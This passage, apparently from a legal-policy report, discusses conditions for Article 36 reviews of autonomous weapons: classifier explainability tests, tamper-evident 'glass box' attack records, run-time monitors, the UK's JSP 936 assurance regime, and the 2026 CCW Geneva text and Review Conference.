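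Others can argue that the law concerns a weapon's effects, so sufficient testing can replace an explanation. Wood comes close to this position, citing missiles that home in on radar transmissions. Their users need to predict what they will hit, and an explanation of how they work would add little. Kwik and Van Engers themselves cite the lawyer William Fenrick's view that a weapon's reliability can be judged only by its overall performance. The argument works well for a narrow task in surroundings that engineers can reproduce.

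Testing works less well when testers do not know what to vary. 300 trials without an error are evidence that the error rate is about 1% at most, but only in circumstances like those of the trials. Engineers who don't know that a classifier relies on grass to identify a tank have no reason to test it on the same tank on sand. Dustin Lewis, in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, suggests that reviewers check whether software uses proxies for legally relevant characteristics. Olive-green paint could be such a proxy, but software that relied on it would mistake a farmer's used army lorry for a military vehicle.

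Average test results also do not show whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify a target when activating the weapon, because the duty applies to the actual object. Verifying that object does not necessarily require an explanation of the system's label. A second camera showing farm workers unloading pipes from the vehicle would be better evidence than any heat map explaining the label.

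In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), a later chapter, Kwik and Van Engers read IHL as setting a minimum for both performance and explainability, and as putting performance first once a weapon meets both. This is sensible, because a classifier that mistakes fewer civilian lorries for launchers is better than one that explains its mistakes more clearly. The minimum for explainability should be highest during the review, when an explanation can reveal what to test. If attribution shows that a classifier relies on the background, engineers can put the same vehicles in ten different settings and measure how often the label changes.

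### Conditions that someone can check

The first condition could be a faithfulness test with a pass mark. The numbers here and below are illustrative:

*On 500 images that the developer has not seen, the heat map's deletion score must be at least 0.15 lower than the score for a random order. Engineers must hide patches by removing them from the network's calculations, in steps of 5%. When they randomise the network's parameters, no more than 20% of the reddest tenth of patches may stay the same. The background's average Shapley share must not exceed 20%. The engineers repeat all three tests after every software update.*

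Two random selections of a tenth of the patches would overlap by 10% on average, so a limit of 20% allows for some chance overlap. All eight networks in the radar study would fail the limit on background, so their developers would have to retrain them on more varied images, which is the aim of the condition. The reviewer should also follow Ribeiro's example and have the engineers train a copy of the classifier with a hidden fault, for example by adding a small mark to every training picture of a tank. If the reviewing team cannot find this fault from the explanations, it should not rely on the explanations to find accidental ones.

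The second condition sets a time limit for the operator. In a simulator, operators see a label and its explanation, and must say what evidence the classifier used and whether to accept the label. At least 95% of answers must arrive within five seconds, and at least 90% must describe the evidence correctly. Operators must also reject wrong labels at least as often as they do without the explanation. An average time would be misleading because one answer in ten could take 15 seconds and the average could still be four. If the explanation fails this test, the engineers should remove it from the operator's screen and keep it for reviewers and investigators.

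The third condition is a fallback for when there is no adequate explanation. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests programming a weapon to engage a target only if its explanation meets set criteria. For example, the drone might need at least 80% of the heat map's weight to fall on the vehicle. This would catch a classifier that relied on the grass, but it would not protect the farmer, because the pipes are on the lorry. A map that outlines every vehicle regardless of the label would also meet this threshold every time, so the explanation method must first pass the faithfulness test.

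A safer fallback would treat a vehicle as unidentified if the classifier's explanation is missing, fails the criteria or takes the operator too long to understand. The drone could not attack until the operator had confirmed the target with a source that the classifier did not use. If the operator had no such source, or no working link to the drone, the drone would not attack. Lewis also suggests that reviewers consider thresholds for deactivation. For instance, if more than 5% of vehicles on a mission triggered the fallback, the operator would switch the classifier off, because the surroundings might differ from those in the tests.

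This fallback would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, because an unidentified object left alone could kill the crew. The reviewer could allow the ship's defences to rely instead on speed and heading, which Wood describes as the main criteria that existing close-in weapons use. The crew can check both on radar without an image classifier, although the Patriot incidents show that a friendly aircraft's flight path can look like a missile's.

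## Recording engagements to check that conditions were met

A reviewer can require operators to watch live video of a target for at least ten seconds before ordering an attack. The condition achieves little if nobody can check afterwards whether they did, and the forces that hold the evidence may want to change it after a mistake. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to detect such changes. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

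Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wanted a way to verify compliance with a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones. The same drone can be either, depending on its software, and a state could load different software soon after an inspection. They therefore proposed using records of an attack to check afterwards whether a person had controlled it. These records could also help investigators check whether many of the conditions in a legal review were met.

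### How the glass box works

The proposal relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record. Changing a single character of the record produces a different code. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop after "dog", the code begins ef537f25. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a video from its code, or make a second video with the same code.

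The sequence has six steps:

1. The control console records the video and other data in front of the operator, the operator's commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records identity codes for the operator and the commander, who might carry them in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console stores the time and a hash of the record up to that moment. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to inspection.
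3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console's glass box sends its code to the one on the weapon, which shows that the console and the weapon were in contact.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the codes and check the glass boxes. The full records stay with the state.
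6. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors calculate its hash and compare it with the code they collected.

The table gives an invented record of an attack by a remotely operated drone. Real codes would be longer.

| Time | Event | Stored in |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Live video shows a lorry, which the software labels "rocket launcher" | Console |
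| 14:02:31.4 | The operator selects the lorry | Console |
| 14:02:38.9 | The operator orders the attack, using operator key 17 and commander key 4 | Console |
| 14:02:39.0 | Code 5b90 for the console's record | Console's glass box |
| 14:02:40.3 | The drone fires; code e21c for the drone's data | Drone's glass box |
| 14:02:40.8 | Code 5b90 arrives from the console | Drone's glass box |

The operator had 28.9 seconds of video before ordering the attack, so the forces met the ten-second condition. The order came 1.4 seconds before the shot. If someone later deletes a few frames in which a child walks past the lorry, the hash of the shortened record will no longer match the one that the inspectors hold.

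The keys do not prove who pressed the button, since an operator can lend a key to a colleague. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and filming the operator's hands only partly solves the problem.

The recorded times do not prove that the drone waited for the order, either. Software that had already chosen the lorry and would have fired at 14:02:40 without the order could leave the same record. If the record includes the software's digital fingerprint, inspectors can run the same version, withhold the order and see whether the drone fires.

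The record also doesn't show whether the operator understood the picture. A gap of 0.4 seconds between the first video and the order would show that the operator had not examined the target, but in a gap of 28.9 seconds the operator could have been studying it carefully or daydreaming. Inserted test cases measure attention better because they show whether operators catch mistakes.

No operator orders each attack by an autonomous weapon, so the record would instead have to contain the commander's activation order, the limits on time and area, and the sensor data the weapon used to select each target. Investigators could then check whether the weapon had stayed within its limits, but not whether a person would have chosen the same target.

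### Lost weapons, missing records and false data

Many drones destroy themselves when they attack, along with any glass box on board. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both codes. If jamming has cut the link, the last part of the record is lost. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on records to check whether a drone that attacked out of contact met a condition such as "break off if a civilian appears".

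Records may also be missing because nobody lodged them, and a hash protects only records whose code someone has stored. The glass box on the weapon helps because it can detect shots independently. If it has recorded 12 shots and the console only 11 orders, the forces have to account for the extra shot. They could also include the previous record's code in each new record, so that deleting a record would leave a visible break in the chain.

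Auditors need to decide how to treat missing records before they start. Suppose they pick 60 attacks at random. If all 60 records show no breach, that is good evidence that the breach rate is below about 5%. If three records are missing and the auditors ignore them, the other 57 still seem to support almost the same conclusion. If the auditors count the missing three as breaches, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Counting them as breaches is safer, because otherwise a unit could improve its results by losing its worst records.

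False data is harder to deal with. If an enemy fakes the satellite signals that a drone uses for navigation, the drone may attack a village outside its approved area while recording a position inside it. The hash would still match, so investigators would have to compare the record with other evidence, such as the location of the crater or a witness's video. Altmann also wants inspectors to interview witnesses and search the internet for signs of a breach, such as a swarm splitting into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

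The proposal protects most military secrets, since the full records stay with the state. Altmann expects the treaty organisation to request these records only once they no longer matter to the fighting, perhaps months later. Anyone who stole the organisation's database would learn how many attacks took place and when, because each code has a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish".

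A state may also want to reveal the times in a record without revealing the video. With one hash for the whole record, inspectors need every part of it to check any part. The forces can avoid this by calculating a separate hash for each part and then a hash of those hashes:

$$H = h\bigl(h(r_1)\,\|\,h(r_2)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,h(r_k)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the hash function, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the parts of the record, and $\|$ means joining codes end to end. To reveal only the times, $r_1$, the state hands over $r_1$ and the codes for the other parts. The inspectors recalculate $H$ and compare it with the value they hold. The state has to add a long random number to any short part, such as a two-digit operator number, before calculating its code. Otherwise, the inspectors could find the operator number by calculating the codes for all 100 possibilities.

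Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and the software for calculating hashes is widely used. He acknowledges that engineers still have to develop and test the glass boxes and systematically study how states might cheat.

### Enforcing limits during an attack

Records help investigators after an attack, when civilians may already be dead. A run-time monitor, software that watches a system while it operates and intervenes if it is about to cross a limit, can enforce some limits beforehand. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a complex controller that nobody has fully verified operates the system. A simpler, trusted monitor checks whether the controller's behaviour stays within a safe range, and a fallback controller takes over if it does not.

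*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a monitor for small drones. It enforces a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, forbidden areas and a battery reserve, even if the mission-planning software outputs reasons for exceptions to these limits. A weapon's monitor could similarly enforce the speed, area and time limits in an approval, and prevent the weapon from being armed if dust covered the camera.

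A limit needs more detail before a programmer can enforce it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal to monitor and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. These details affect where the threshold should be. Suppose a drone flies at speed $v$, updates its position every $t_u$ seconds, takes $t_r$ seconds to turn back and may misjudge its position by $e$ metres. To keep it inside an approved area, the monitor must act at a distance $m$ from the edge:

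$$m = v(t_u + t_r) + e$$

For a drone flying at 30 metres a second, with one update a second, half a second to turn and a possible error of 10 metres, the margin is 55 metres. A monitor that acted only when the drone reached the edge would always be too late.

The monitor's calculations add almost nothing to the delay. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested monitors on simulated medical evacuations and supply missions, and the checks took only microseconds. An independent program also flagged five of the six moments when the main monitor reported a breach of the rules on the order of events. However, none of the test cases left out a required clearance, so the tests did not show whether the monitor would catch a missing one, which is the most important case for a weapon. A reviewer should have engineers deliberately break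 every rule, including by withholding the commander's authorisation, and measure how long the monitor takes to respond. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) likewise lists injected violations and response times among the evidence that a monitor works.

How a system responds to a violation matters as much as whether it detects one. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, found that the most common response was to notify a human operator. Notification is suitable when a battery is running low but useless two seconds before impact, when the monitor has to abort the attack itself or let it continue.

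A monitor can also enforce every limit correctly while the classifier fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that limits on position, speed and weather do not always match the range of images a learned model can handle. A drone may be in the right area, at the right speed and in clear weather, but have low sun shining straight into its camera, so the monitor would also need to check the images, for example by measuring glare and blur.

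The monitor's log is useful even if nobody breaches a limit. If the monitor blocked 2 of every 100 attacks in June and 15 of every 100 in September, the surroundings or the sensors have probably changed, and the reviewer should find out why. The log should also include every override, since soldiers will look for a way around a monitor that often blocks them without good reason.

### Which conditions can a machine enforce?

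*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four tests for whether software can enforce a rule. The software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to apply, people can tolerate the interruption, and a review after the event would be too late. The table shows how these tests apply to conditions for several weapons and decision-support systems.

| Condition | How to check it | Why |
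|---|---|---|
| No autonomous fire above 10 km/h | The software locks the gun | A sensor measures speed before each shot |
| Ten seconds of video before an order | The software disables the attack button for ten seconds | A clock is enough |
| At most 30 nominations per analyst per shift | The software stops at 30, and auditors look for shared logins | Analysts can use each other's accounts |
| One source of evidence that the software did not use | Auditors examine a random sample of files | Two reports may rely on the same intercepted call |
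| A careful assessment of civilian harm before a strike on a home | Investigators question the commander and read the assessment | No sensor can measure care |

The last condition comes from Buchan, who thinks a review of Israel's Where's Daddy? system should require such an assessment before any attack, because it tracks people to their homes. The review should also require commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present. A log can show that a commander completed a form at 21:14 and ordered the strike at 21:15, but only an inquiry can establish whether the commander knew that a family of six lived there or considered waiting until morning. Investigators should question the commander before showing anyone the recording, because people tend to fit their memories to what they have just seen.

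*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software evaluate legal instruments whenever an AI system acts, and that every system be tied to an identified person or organisation. This would suit the speed limit but not proportionality, because the law does not put a number on "excessive" harm. Programmers could enforce only a substitute, such as a maximum number of people near the target, and a strike below that maximum could still be unlawful.

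### The British system

The United Kingdom has a national system for collecting evidence about military AI. Its main document is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 covers everything from weapons to personnel software, but exempts some everyday tools such as predictive text.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the senior officer who receives it must understand and accept the risk. For each approved use, the forces must state who is responsible and how people exercise control.

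Several of the directive's requirements resemble review conditions. Project teams must define the system's operating context, tell operators what it is, and have measures to limit the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. They must show that the system behaves safely when it meets something outside that context. Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its surroundings and performance. If it behaves unacceptably, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

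The directive requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate" but does not specify one, so the legal reviewer would have to choose it. For a drone that is not allowed to select targets in snow, that could mean every five minutes or once a day. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) identifies a more serious gap. The section of JSP 936 on legal and ethical questions has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law, and the directive's passages on assurance do not mention legal aspects. The directive asks teams to analyse which functions belong to people and which to machines, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews, but it does not ask them to show afterwards that they have met a review's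 conditions. A project could therefore have a complete ethics file that omits the ban on snow.

The ministry could close this gap by making every condition a claim in the system's assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an assurance case as claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the armed vehicle, the claim might be that the gun never fires autonomously above 10 kilometres an hour. The evidence might be 300 trials in which the gun locked. The argument would be that the vehicles in service have the same software and speed sensor as the one in the trials. If a mechanic fits a different sensor, the argument no longer holds, even though the evidence is unchanged, and somebody has to repeat the trials.

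These files go out of date quickly if the software changes every week. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), on software-defined defence, describes a tool that produces a new time-stamped assurance record with each update, so that officials can see what changed and why. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense organise evidence under explicit claims and maintain it while a system is in use.

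A shorter document can give the main points to the people who buy and use a system. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* provides a template for a system card, on which suppliers describe a system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The card would be a good place to quote the review's conditions word for word. It could not show that anyone had met them, because a supplier completes it before the forces deploy the system.

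The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) called the department's work on responsible AI "formative" and identified a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. It also says that the senior officers do not test or certify individual systems. Their annual statements cover whether an organisation has suitable procedures, which is not evidence that a particular drone stayed out of the snow.

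Outside help is also scarce. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that the supply of and demand for assurance services are both limited. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including whether the evidence is adequate. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams.

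### Who should do the checking?

The unit that used the weapon can check the records fastest and knows the circumstances best, but it has the strongest reason to excuse a breach. An internal inspector can choose records at random and compare units. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but does not require it.

A parliament could hold a ministry to account without seeing any secret limits by asking for the number of attacks, blocked attacks, overrides and missing records for each type of weapon. If one unit overrode its monitors ten times as often as the others, a committee could ask why in a closed session. A court usually acts only after somebody brings a case, and by then the record may be years old. If an office outside the unit had stored the record's hash on the day of the attack, the judge could at least be confident that nobody had rewritten the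 record since.

Experts disagree about whether other states could verify compliance. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann thinks records could establish human control with adequate certainty, but he accepts that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously, so the disagreement is limited. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining the glass box with routine inspections and national intelligence, which should reveal any large secret programme.

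Compliance with the conditions set by Article 36 reviews is harder to verify than compliance with a ban, because outsiders do not know the conditions. An inspector with a perfect record of an attack in snow cannot call it a breach without knowing that the review forbade attacks in snow. The campaign group Article 36 observed in 2016 that states' calls for openness had focused on procedures and national capacity. Boulanin, quoted by SIPRI, thinks openness about procedures could still start a "virtuous circle" by letting states demonstrate their commitment to the law and helping others set up reviews. This openness would not show whether a unit had obeyed a particular restriction. Drawing on other kinds of regulation, the campaign group and a Harvard law clinic suggested publishing certain results of reviews and involving independent bodies in enforcement.

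States have a good reason to refuse full publication, because an enemy who learned that a drone may not select targets in snow would move its tanks when it snowed. Confidential inspection could avoid this. On the day of approval, the state would give an outside body a hash of the conditions, which would prevent the state from inventing more lenient ones after an attack. If someone later questioned an attack, a few inspectors bound to secrecy would read the conditions and the record, check both against their hashes, and publish only whether the forces had complied.

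Arms control experts are working on similar methods for more sensitive objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let states verify treaty limits while keeping the details secret. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that one such proof, for a language model with 13 billion parameters, took 803 seconds. That is far too slow to use during an attack but acceptable for an inquiry months later.

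States might not use such powers even if they have them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no such inspection has ever taken place. However, Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no verification.

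Altmann suggests a first step that needs no treaty: a trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A state accused of bombing a school bus could then release its recording and have the intermediary authenticate it. The state could also refuse to release it, and outsiders would not know whether it was hiding a breach or keeping the quality of its cameras secret.

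## The 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

An investigator can compare the record of an attack only with the conditions a state set for its own weapon. States have spent about ten years in Geneva discussing rules that would apply to all of them. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

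On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report that contains "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The wording is cautious because the states disagreed about whether to write a treaty. Several elements resemble conditions that a legal reviewer might attach to an approval, such as limits on a weapon's mission, realistic testing, and operator training.

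The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a draft called the rolling text since 2024. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists rolling texts from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegations changed important paragraphs in the last days of the talks, so a reviewer quoting an element should take it from the final report, not from commentary on the July draft.

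### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and cause loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. The description therefore appears to exclude a device that can only disable electronics, but it covers a drone that destroys radar stations if the drone can kill the crew.

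Hours before the adoption, the chair put his reading of the paragraph on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A drone with an autonomous mode would count as autonomous even if its owners promised never to use that mode. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. In his reading, a weapon that chooses within a class is autonomous. The American directive makes much the same distinction.

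Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording left the station out. The new wording could also cover a loose network in which one drone films a vehicle, a computer elsewhere labels it and a distant gun fires. Sari warns that equipment that is not a weapon might then need an Article 36 review simply because it could feed data to one.

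The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. A reviewer can avoid much of the argument over the definition by listing in the approval the combinations of camera, software and gun that engineers have tested. A unit that connected the gun to a different camera would then breach the approval, whatever the definition covers.

### The measures on human control

The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law. (The initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It then listed measures that states "should" take:

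- A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.
- Operators can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
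- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

A reviewer could turn most of this list into checkable conditions by adding numbers. The rule on mission parameters is also useful, because engineers can test it by trying to make the software extend its own search area. But the word "significantly" could still allow the gun that learns to shoot at crossroads, since its target list and search area stay the same.

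The July draft placed the measures in four subparagraphs. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep this level of detail. A week after the session, the chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the final elements still require control and human judgement and specify how people exercise them.

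### Reviews, tests and explanations

The table compares the December draft with later changes to several other elements.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must" by 4 September | Stronger wording |
| Tests | Realistic simulations of use | July draft: realistic and variable operational environments | Stronger |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not listed as requirements | July draft adds all four | Stronger |
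| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that people understand it | States ensure that people can understand it | Weaker |
| Types of target | "Military objects" only | July draft drops the limit | Weaker |
| Making, buying or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Chair deletes the paragraph on 3 September | Weaker |

The December wording on legal reviews closely followed Article 36, including the phrase "in some or all circumstances". But it listed reviews among the things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", although parties to Additional Protocol I are already obliged to conduct them. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the March session, asked states to delete that second phrase and negotiate the text into a binding instrument. By September, the paragraph on reviews contained the stronger verb "must", but the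 text was still not binding.

The December draft also asked states to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This is a good trigger for review because it covers the retrained tank classifier even if the drone's purpose is unchanged. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair explained that the revised text used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Buchan and the Australian department also use "material", but the word doesn't specify how large a change must be either.

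The reference to tests in variable environments improves on the December wording, which a state could have met with realistic simulations of one summer landscape. The classifiers that recognised vehicles partly by the grass around them would probably have done well in such a simulation. The text gives no number of trials and no pass mark, so the reviewer still has to choose them.

The chair's reason for changing "understand" to "can understand" was that a state can hardly guarantee that people have understood something. A state can still test whether they have. Under the weaker wording, a clear manual might be enough even if no operator has read it. The chair's later summary of the adopted report also uses "can understand".

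The December draft called for instructions, understandable interfaces and training in a weapon's capabilities and limitations. It also called on states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Either a single slide in a training course or a permanent programme of false test cases might satisfy that phrase. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias in the 3 September revision, so some form of them was still in the text at that point.

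The four qualities in the July draft are distinct. A drone that mistakes every bus for a tank is predictable but not reliable. A drone that makes no mistakes in 300 trials may be reliable, but if it keeps no records, nobody can trace what it did. A reviewer could test for the qualities separately by asking operators to predict the drone's behaviour, setting an error limit, having auditors reconstruct 20 attacks from the records, and applying the tests of explanations described for the image classifier. On 3 September, the chair reported that some delegations thought the terms in one paragraph, apparently the one on the four qualities, had no agreed meaning in IHL. He had kept the paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms required in this context.

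### Targets that are military by nature

Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian bus is one by use while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it goes back to carrying schoolchildren.

The ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its working paper gives the example of a bus in military use, which the weapon may strike after the bus has returned to civilian use. The organisation traces the limit to earlier rolling texts, although the December version uses only the term "military objects", which is not standard in IHL and could mean any lawful military target. The limit was gone by July. The ICRC asked states to restore it, but the chair's 3 September list of changes did not include it.

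There is a serious military argument against limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. An enemy can load missiles onto a civilian lorry or pack a fishing boat with explosives and steer it at a warship, and IHL allows forces to attack both. The limit would forbid an autonomous weapon from stopping the boat, even with no other vessel for miles. An exception for objects that are attacking at that moment would allow an attack on the boat, but not on a parked lorry loaded with missiles.

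Limiting targets to tanks and missile launchers would remove the hardest recognition problem, because a sensor can often identify a tank by its shape but can rarely determine what is inside a lorry. A reviewer could also check this limit far more easily than a limit to "vehicles in military use". Some dangers would remain, since a tank's crew may be surrendering or a family may be sheltering beside it.

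The ICRC also proposed adding a ban on weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The working paper cites the difficulty of recognising wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also argues that police forces, which human rights law generally allows to use force only as a last resort, might adopt such weapons. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire the weapons. A reviewer can do little about either risk, since conditions on an approval bind the state's own forces and not whoever captures or copies the weapon.

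### What states thought they had agreed

The December draft used wording of varying strength. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon against civilians, or if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States "must" investigate incidents that may involve violations. Most of the practical measures, including those on control, reviews, testing and training, used "should". The chair struggled with these verbs until the end, and he deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

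Türkiye gave the fullest public account of how a government understood the verbs. Its delegate listed paragraphs that contained "must", including the one on legal reviews, and recorded that they reflected only existing obligations. Each state would conduct reviews as its own obligations required. On this reading, the text creates no new duty to review weapons. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan would reply that states outside the Protocol must also review their weapons.

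Türkiye also recorded its view that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The point about constant control is hard to dispute, since requiring it would ban most of the weapons the text describes. Whether the references set a new legal standard is more contentious. The United States objected in 2025 to treating human control as a new standard, and its own directive refers to "appropriate" human judgment. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

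Other governments wanted more. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations, but it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Switzerland had called the 3 September revision the minimum it could accept. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiating from. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

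In 2017, the campaign group Article 36 proposed that national legal reviews should implement an international duty of human control. States would agree on the duty, and reviewers would apply it to particular weapons. Currently, reviewers compare a weapon with rules written for human soldiers and have to work out how much control those rules imply. The proposal would give them a firmer standard, provided that the duty was specific. If it required only "context-appropriate" control, reviewers would still have to decide how much control was enough.

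### The November Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the conference's work on the subject, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. International controls had broad support, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution on 29 October.

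The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

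States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028, and left its legal force undecided. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but other accounts report the same result. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

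A mandate to "elaborate" could lead to either a protocol or a non-binding declaration. Because the mandate requires consensus, a state can block a draft rule in 2028 as easily as it blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026.

### What a reviewer can do with the text now

The September report does not by itself oblige a reviewer to impose any condition. The duty to review still comes from Article 36 for parties to the Protocol, and from customary law or national policy for other states. A reviewer would have no legal basis for rejecting a drone solely because it was not "explainable" in the sense of the Geneva text. But if nobody could foresee the drone's effects, the reviewer could reject it under IHL without citing that text.

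Reviewers can still use the text as a list of questions. If a manufacturer offers a drone tested only over farmland, the reviewer can point out that the state's diplomats joined a consensus on measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and ask why the drone wasn't tested elsewhere. Officials may find that harder to dismiss than one lawyer's opinion. The approval should then state the answer as a number or a named place, because wording as general as the Geneva text's would leave the commander guessing.

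A reviewer should also plan for legal changes from 2028 onward. A drone that enters service in 2027 could remain in use for 15 years, and in that time the state that owns it may join a protocol that forbids such drones to target people. The approval could require a new review as soon as the state accepts a new instrument. The purchase contract could also require software that lets engineers permanently remove a type of target. If one classifier identifies both soldiers and vehicles, removing soldiers as a target type may require retraining it and repeating the trials.

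### One drone, two countries

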